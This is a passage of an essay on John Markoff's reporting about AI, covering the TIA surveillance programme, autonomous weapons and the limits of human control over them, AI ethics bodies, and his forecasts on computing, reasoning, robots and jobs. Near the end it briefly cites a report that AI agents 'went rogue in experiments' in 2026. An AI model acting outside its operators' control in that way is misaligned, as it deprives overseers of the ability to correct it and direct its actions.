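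They gave the example of a group of foreign visitors who took flying lessons in different parts of the country and booked flights for the same day. Neither fact alone might attract attention, but a system that linked both facts to the same people might raise an alarm. Dorothy Denning, a computer security expert at the Naval Postgraduate School, doubted that anyone knew enough about terrorists' preparations to tell the software what to look for.

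Barbara Simons, a past president of the Association for Computing Machinery, told Markoff that many of her colleagues worried about what a future administration might do with the system. "Once you've got it in place you can't control it," she said. The public could lose control of the system's operators even if the system worked exactly as they intended. Poindexter may have seen this danger too. Several defence contractors said he had suggested putting an independent body such as the Red Cross in charge of the system, though a DARPA spokeswoman did not recall any such discussion.

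In February 2003, Congress barred the Pentagon from using the system against American citizens and demanded a full description of the plans, according to CBS News' *Pentagon Seeks Vast Data Vault*. It is hard to say how much Markoff's reporting contributed to this, since other journalists and privacy groups were also reporting or campaigning on the system. But *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)*, a history of the programme by the privacy group EPIC, begins with the Times report of November 2002.

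In October 2001, Horvitz started an advisory group, with DARPA's sponsorship, to ask whether the government could search data for terrorists and still protect privacy. Some of its 41 members proposed a "black box" that would alert analysts to a suspicious pattern. The analysts would then need legal approval similar to that required for a wiretap. Other members doubted that technical safeguards would be enough to prevent abuse.

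Markoff's own worries about control were closer to this than to an intelligence explosion, for which he thought there was no scientific evidence. In remarks to The Atlantic that Afflictor reproduces, he described young adults as living in "a soup of algorithms" that tell them where to eat and whom to date. He called this a subtle way of shifting control, and "sort of soft fascism in a way". That phrase is much too strong for advice people can ignore. But he was right to ask whether these systems work in their users' interest, and the question applies to companies as much as to the Pentagon.

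### Weapons that choose their targets

*War Machines* (2010), Markoff's report from an Army training school, describes three technicians using video-game-style controllers to operate a small spying robot, a drone and a tracked vehicle with a machine gun and a grenade launcher. One technician turned the armed robot's camera until it showed a sniper on a roof, and the gun fired two bursts of blanks. These robots were not autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack.

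Joseph Dyer, an executive at the robot maker iRobot, defended such machines by saying that "they can fire second". The operator is in no danger and can take time to avoid shooting an innocent person. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, predicted that countries would start wars more easily because their operators would be safe. Both could be right, since a country might fight more carefully but also more often. The article also quotes John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School, who was confident that AI would commit fewer ethical lapses than human soldiers. His claim is about machines that make their own decisions, so a remote-controlled exercise could not test it.

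Four years later, Markoff (2014) described a clearer case in *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*. In a test off the coast of California, an Air Force bomber launched an experimental missile. Halfway to its destination, the missile cut contact with its operators. It then chose which of three ships to attack and hit an unmanned freighter.

A 2012 Pentagon directive distinguished semiautonomous weapons, for which a person chooses the targets, from fully autonomous ones. According to the Deccan Herald's reprint of the article, the Pentagon classed the new missile as semiautonomous. The physicist Mark Gubrud called it "artificial intelligence outside human control". Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that wrote the directive, said it was "valid to ask if this crosses the line", which suggests that the directive had not drawn the line very clearly.

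The article also suggests that killer robots already existed, so the Asilomar researchers did not need the words "or will be soon" in their statement about them. Israel's Harpy missile circles until an enemy switches on a radar, then destroys it. An early version of the American Tomahawk, withdrawn in the early 1990s, could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon without direct human control. But these weapons targeted radars and ships, which are easier to recognise than a person carrying a rifle.

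By 2016 DARPA was working on that harder problem. Rosenberg and Markoff watched engineers test a small unarmed drone over a replica of a Middle Eastern village on Cape Cod (*The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*, 2016). The engineers told the drone where to go and what to look for, and it decided how to search. It picked out men with imitation rifles and correctly classified a photographer pointing a camera at it as no threat, a situation in which soldiers have made fatal mistakes. On one pass, it could not tell whether a minaret was part of a building or an armed man.

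The Pentagon called its strategy "centaur warfighting", after the half-human creature of Greek myth. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, took the idea from an account of amateur chess players who had beaten both champions and supercomputers with the help of ordinary computers. He wanted autonomous weapons to augment soldiers' creativity and problem-solving rather than replace them, and he promised that "there will always be a man in the loop" for decisions over life and death. This is very close to the language of Engelbart's laboratory, which the Pentagon had also funded, and it means that a designer can follow Markoff's preference for augmentation while building a better weapon.

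Work's promise also runs into the handoff problem. Chess players have time to consider the computer's suggestion, but the 2014 article warned that weapons would soon make decisions too quickly for human overseers to keep up. A person with two seconds to object has only formal control. Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, wanted people to have "meaningful" control over the choice of targets and said that being able to override the computer might not be enough.

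A country may break even a sincere promise once it is at war. Peter Singer, a specialist in future warfare, reminded Rosenberg and Markoff that the United States had helped negotiate a treaty against unrestricted submarine warfare after the First World War. Six hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American military abandoned the principle and ordered such attacks on Japanese shipping.

The Pentagon revised its directive in 2023 but kept the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Critics had told Rosenberg and Markoff that this standard was far too broad. The UN secretary-general asked governments to agree on a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force.

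### New institutions for AI safety and ethics

After the 2009 panel, Horvitz persuaded Stanford to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which would assess the field about every five years. In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed warfare, criminal uses and loss of control among the study's possible topics. He expected the harm from delays in using AI, for example in healthcare, to outweigh the concerns that some people had raised. But he thought that anxieties about control "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

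Markoff reported on the launch in the Times of 16 December 2014. Vaughan (2014), a blogger who admired Markoff's work, looked up the committee's members and thought that only one, the lawyer Deirdre Mulligan, seemed ready to accept that AI might have downsides. This was a quick judgement from a web search, but four of the seven people named in the blog post had served on the 2009 panel, so the new study started with much the same outlook.

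The study's first report, in September 2016, examined neither warfare nor the Singularity. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, explained that warfare was outside the scope of a report on city life and that they expected later panels to cover it. Peter Stone, who chaired the report and had also been on the 2009 panel, told Markoff that leaving out the Singularity was "a conscious decision not to give credence to this".

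Markoff also covered the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), its founders described it as a non-profit research company free from any need to make money, and wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". That phrase fits Engelbart's idea of using computers to augment people. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, an example of the commercial pressure Markoff had in mind when he conceded that companies decide largely on profit.

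Markoff was puzzled by some founders of such companies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that Google was reportedly creating an ethics panel when it bought the AI company DeepMind. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had said that human extinction would probably occur and that technology would likely play a part. Markoff called this "an odd position to take" and asked why anyone who believed it would go on developing the technology. One possible answer is that such a person expects others to build it anyway and hopes to do so more safely, but anyone who gives that answer should still be asked Markoff's question.

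In September 2016, Markoff (2016) reported in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* that Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft were privately planning an organisation to set ethical standards for AI. He relied on four unnamed people involved in the project, who said it would ensure that AI research benefited people. He added that the industry was worried about regulators and wanted to police itself. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Code of Ethics for Smart Machines* took him to mean that the companies wanted to head off regulation as much as to prevent harm. Kaufman (2016) reported in *Tech Behemoths Establish Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* that the five companies had launched the Partnership on AI by the end of that month.

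Two days after Markoff's article, mathbabe's *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016) attacked the arrangement, objecting that the public could not know how these insiders understood benefit and harm, or who they thought might be harmed. The criticism is aimed at the companies, but it also points to a weakness in the reporting. Markoff's anonymous sources described their own good intentions, and the article quotes no independent critic of the plan. He did disclose, as readers needed to know, that Horvitz was taking part in the industry talks while funding the Stanford study. The same small circle of researchers was assessing the risks of AI, advising on how to govern it and, in several cases, working for the companies building it.

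## How well did Markoff judge what machines could do, and how soon?

Those researchers were also predicting how fast AI would improve, and Markoff had to decide how much to believe. He had watched the field disappoint people for decades, but he also saw up close that the machines were getting better. His reporting on what AI could already do was often early and accurate. His forecasts, most of which date from 2015, have been less accurate, mainly because he assumed that whatever was limiting AI that year would continue to limit it.

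### The machines he covered

In 2010 the Times ran a series on AI called "Smarter Than You Think", which Markoff wrote with several colleagues. He and Steve Lohr began one article, *Computers Learn to Listen, and Some Talk Back*, with a mother describing her son's illness to an animated face on a screen. The software asked her questions and made an initial diagnosis. The series also included Markoff's first report on Google's cars.

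In February 2011 Markoff reported that Watson, a question-answering computer built by IBM, had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. One of them, Ken Jennings, wrote beneath his final answer, "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords." The night before, Watson had answered "Toronto" in a category about American cities.

A month later, in *Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software*, Markoff described programs that search documents for evidence in lawsuits. A company in Palo Alto had helped analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000. In a 2015 interview with Todd Bishop of the technology site GeekWire, Markoff recalled that such software was displacing paralegals who earned $35 an hour and lawyers who charged $400.

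Markoff's June 2012 article *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* described an experiment at Google in which researchers connected 16,000 processors into an artificial neural network and fed it ten million images from YouTube videos. Nobody labelled the images, but part of the network came to respond to cats' faces. This was an early success for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

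That November Markoff wrote about the method itself. Geoffrey Hinton's students at the University of Toronto had used it to win a contest run by the drug company Merck to find molecules that might lead to new medicines. The article came out within weeks of the image-recognition contest that researchers now usually treat as the start of the deep learning boom. Markoff recognised that the technology was important about as early as a newspaper reporter could have.

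In December 2013 Markoff revealed that Google had bought seven robotics companies in half a year, in an effort led by Andy Rubin, who had built its Android phone business. Markoff later put the total at 13 or more. One of the companies, Industrial Perception, made a robot that unloaded boxes from trucks. A human worker moves a box about every six seconds. The robot had got down to four seconds, and its makers hoped to reach two. A sensor developed for Microsoft's Xbox had made this possible by cutting the price of computer vision from thousands of dollars to hundreds.

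Rubin imagined a Google car driving up to a customer's door and a robot hopping off the back bumper with the package. He left Google in 2014, and in 2017 Google agreed to sell Boston Dynamics, the best known of the robotics companies it had bought. Markoff's report was accurate, but a large purchase by a rich company turned out to be a poor sign of how soon such robots would arrive.

He also saw early what was new about chatbots. In 2015 he and a colleague in Hong Kong wrote about Xiaoice, a Microsoft program with 20 million users in China. Conversations with earlier chatbots had broken down within a few exchanges. Microsoft had collected questions and answers from the Chinese social web, so Xiaoice could reply to almost anything with what a person had once said in a similar exchange. A quarter of its users had typed "I love you" to it. Markoff told Bishop that he saw a clear jump in quality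 and that machines would soon handle many commercial telephone conversations.

### The case against alarm

By July 2015, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had all warned that AI might threaten human existence. In *The Next Wave*, a conversation that the online magazine Edge published that month, Markoff (2015) replied, "I simply don't see it."

His first reason was economic. Under Moore's law, the trend that Engelbart had counted on, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and for decades the price of each transistor fell as well. Ray Kurzweil and others who expected a Singularity around 2045 were relying on computing to keep getting cheaper. But Markoff had "suddenly discovered it was over", as the price of a transistor had not fallen for two years. Kurzweil's answer was that another technology would take over when silicon reached its limits. Markoff conceded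 that he might be right, but said this was not happening yet.

He also thought AI had advanced unevenly. Deep learning had greatly improved object and speech recognition, but there had been no breakthroughs in planning and thinking. As an example, he told Bishop about a program that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI were building to take school tests. Even in tests for ten-year-olds, 40 or 50 percent of the questions included a picture, and the program had trouble recognising the arrows in the diagrams.

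AI's history of missed predictions encouraged Markoff's doubts. In 1958 enthusiasts for the Perceptron, the first neural network, expected thinking machines within a year, and McCarthy's ten-year project also fell short. This record is a good reason to discount the next prediction, but it hardly justifies Markoff's telling Bishop that the odds of self-aware machines by 2045 were "absolutely zero".

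Self-awareness was also the wrong thing to ask about, because a machine does not need to be conscious to be dangerous. Good's intelligence explosion requires only machines that are skilled at designing machines. Markoff saw part of this. He told Bishop that autonomous machines were a separate issue, because people were already handing decisions to software without thinking about the consequences, and that Musk and Hawking had done some good by starting the discussion. He said that if he had to pick an existential threat, it would be genetic engineering.

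### What happened to the cost of computing

In a blog post that August, Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who had known Markoff for years, agreed with him that Moore's law was in trouble and quoted The Economist in support. Engineers could still shrink transistors, but the smaller ones were becoming more expensive, partly because a new factory cost over $6 billion. There was reason for caution, though, because people had predicted this before. The podcast *Talking Humans and Machines with NYT’s John Markoff* (Markoff, Chokshi and Copeland, 2015) discussed the breakdown of Moore's law, which was described in its summary as something "people have long predicted but has never happened yet".

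Suppose Markoff was right about transistors. The slowdown in AI still doesn't follow, because the price of a transistor is only one part of what AI costs. Roughly,

cost of a result = price of one calculation × number of calculations needed.

Chip designers can lower the first term without cheaper transistors by building chips that suit neural networks, and researchers can lower the second by finding better methods. A company that wants more computing power can also spend more. The Economist article that Wladawsky-Berger quoted had already hinted at this when it said that what mattered now was how many transistors could be "fitted economically into a warehouse".

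All three things happened. In 2016 Google announced that it had designed its own chip for neural networks, and researchers kept finding more efficient ways to train and run them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading AI models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, partly because companies were spending more. A doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, is about 1.4-fold a year.

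Markoff had told Edge that "things are slowing down", but the computing that goes into AI was speeding up. A plateau may still come, because companies cannot increase their spending for ever, but it would be at a level of capability far above what he saw then.

### Robots and reasoning

Markoff had just returned from the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in southern California. He counted 25 teams there, while Wladawsky-Berger counted 23. The organisers wanted robots that could work in a disaster like the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks, which included driving a vehicle, going through a door, turning a crank, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. Most failed at the second task, the door. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was watching, said, "If you're worried about the Terminator, just keep your door closed." Three robots finished. The winner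 took about 45 minutes, and Markoff reckoned that a person could do all the tasks in about five.

This is a good joke but weak evidence about superintelligence. Wladawsky-Berger pointed out that human operators were guiding the robots over wireless networks, so people could do much of the thinking, yet the robots still couldn't manage the door. Their trouble was probably more with balance, hands and sight than with reasoning, and a computer that can't open a door might still be excellent at mathematics.

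Reasoning did come first. In March 2016, eight months after the Edge conversation, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It won by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves, which is planning, though within the rules of a single game.

In July 2025, experimental AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That was enough for a gold-medal score. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit.

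This requires planning and thinking, in any ordinary sense of the words. Markoff described the machines of 2015 fairly, but he expected them to take decades to get from perception to thought, and they took about one. He also told Bishop that machines would not design themselves "in our lifetime", which now looks doubtful because designing a better AI system consists largely of reasoning about mathematics and code.

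He was a better judge of robots. He doubted that they would wait on tables or flip hamburgers as soon as people expected, and he later told Lever Talent that consumer robots had still hardly progressed beyond the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He based his doubts on the lack of breakthroughs in planning and thinking, but the robots that failed at the door suggest that hands and balance were at least as big an obstacle.

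Markoff was again too confident about cars. He gave a "zero" chance that Bishop's four-year-old daughter would be riding in a fully autonomous car within 12 years, but by 2023 he was watching cars with nobody in them drive past him in San Francisco.

### After ChatGPT

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Markoff heard two radio DJs joking about chatbots in Taupō, a small resort town in New Zealand. He was astonished at how fast the technology had spread. He told the story that May in an interview for Emerson Collective's podcast *Technically Optimistic*, calling chatbots a "phase change" and saying that his book *Machines of Loving Grace* "now seems like ancient history".

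When the interviewer asked how far he was sold on AI's future impact, however, Markoff said, "I'm so skeptical," and compared the promises with those made about self-driving cars. He had asked ChatGPT for a biography of Philip Taubman, a former Washington bureau chief of the Times, and all four points in it were wrong. He used chatbots for his own writing, as what he called an augmentation tool, but checked everything. He was scornful of AI agents, programs such as AutoGPT that try to make a language model complete a whole task by itself. He said they were great demonstrations but "don't work yet."

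That was true at the time, and the word "yet" was sensible. By late 2026 people had different complaints. WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* lists agents that "went rogue in experiments" among the events of the year.

In the same podcast interview, Markoff said that in Silicon Valley "the visionaries are always wrong" about anything more than two or three years away. He used himself as an example. In December 1993 he had introduced readers to the World Wide Web as a map to the buried treasures of the information age. By treasures he meant information, but within two years the Web's riches lay in commerce. The rule also fits his prediction, in *The Next Wave*, that augmented reality would follow the smartphone as the next great computing platform. He later told Lever Talent that he was disappointed by its slow progress. But by his own rule he should not have given odds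 for 2045, and the rule applies to forecasts of little change as much as to forecasts of great change.

Markoff has continued to discuss language models, including in Core Memory's February 2025 podcast interview, *On Steve Jobs, Drugs, AI, Risk and the Enduring Magic*.

Nobody can yet say whether Markoff was right to dismiss the threat to human existence. WNYC's programme note also says that people discussed human extinction "constantly" in 2026. That shows how far the worry has spread since Markoff was answering a few famous men, but not whether it is justified. His two main reasons for dismissing the threat, that computing had stalled and that machines cannot think, no longer hold. Anyone defending his conclusion, or the similar scepticism of the Asilomar panel, now needs other arguments, such as that people can keep very capable machines under control.

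### Would the robots come "just in time"?

Markoff's views on jobs moved in the other direction, from alarm to reassurance. His early reporting on software that did lawyers' work had left him, he told Bishop, with "my hair on fire" about a coming "jobpocalypse". He expected automation in Chinese factories to put huge numbers of people out of work and perhaps cause a revolution. When he made this case at dinner to Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won a Nobel prize in economics, Kahneman told him that he had it wrong and that in China the robots were going to come "just in time".

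He meant that China was ageing after decades of its one-child policy, so its workforce would shrink. Markoff found the same pattern elsewhere. Europe was spending $1 billion on robots to care for old people, and by 2020 the world would have more people over 65 than under five for the first time. He concluded that most writers on automation were considering the labour force as it was, when they should have considered how it would change.

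This is a good correction, but it works only if the machines do the work that the missing people would have done. A program that reads legal documents cannot care for the elderly, and Markoff acknowledged to Lever Talent that giving an elderly person a shower safely was still an unsolved problem. The argument also depends on the country. When someone in the Seattle audience asked where people would find new jobs in countries whose populations were still growing, he replied, "I don't have a good answer."

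His new position put him at odds with Martin Ford, whose *Rise of the Robots* had just come out, and with Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who wrote *The Second Machine Age*. He said such books predicted that there would be no more jobs. This was unfair to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who argued that technology would make society richer and more unequal, not that work would disappear. The disagreement was friendly enough that Markoff shared a stage with Ford and the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan on the day the Edge conversation appeared, and Ford called the discussion constructive, according to Robohub's *A conversation with Jerry Kaplan, Martin Ford and John Markoff* (2015).

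These books repeatedly contrasted Instagram, which had 13 programmers, with Kodak, the bankrupt photography company that had once employed 140,000 people. Markoff answered that Kodak had ruined itself through bad strategy, since its rival Fuji survived the same change in technology. He added that Instagram could not have existed without the modern internet, which had created perhaps 2.5 to 5 million jobs. His first point is strong, but in the second he counts the jobs the internet created without subtracting those it destroyed.

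Markoff also thought that some jobs would survive because customers liked having people do them. He told Bishop that a machine could already make a latte as well as a barista, but few people would want to go to a Starbucks without staff. When he asked the audience who would, several people put up their hands. He had read what economists said about whether automation would create or destroy more jobs overall, and was convinced that "nobody has a clue".

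American employment figures up to 2025 did not show the end of work. Markoff told Bishop that 140 million Americans were working, more than ever before, and ten years later employers had almost 160 million on their payrolls. He also liked to recall Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995), which came out just before a decade of strong economic growth.

However, a total doesn't show who gains and who loses. Most of that growth also came before ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence of what language models will do to office work, where Markoff's worries had begun. He granted to Bishop that there was evidence of automation eliminating jobs in the middle of the economy, though the new jobs he had looked at made the pattern less clear. WNYC lists job loss and extinction among the fears that people discussed constantly in 2026, so the alarm he had put aside has returned, whether or not it is justified.

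In his later conversation with Lever Talent, Markoff was still sceptical that automation was eliminating jobs, and cited census data showing that very few job categories had vanished. He conceded that creative work, which people had assumed was safe, might be easier for machines than expected. But counting vanished categories is a poor way to measure automation's effect on jobs. If employers kept all their paralegals but stopped hiring new ones, the census would still list paralegals for decades.
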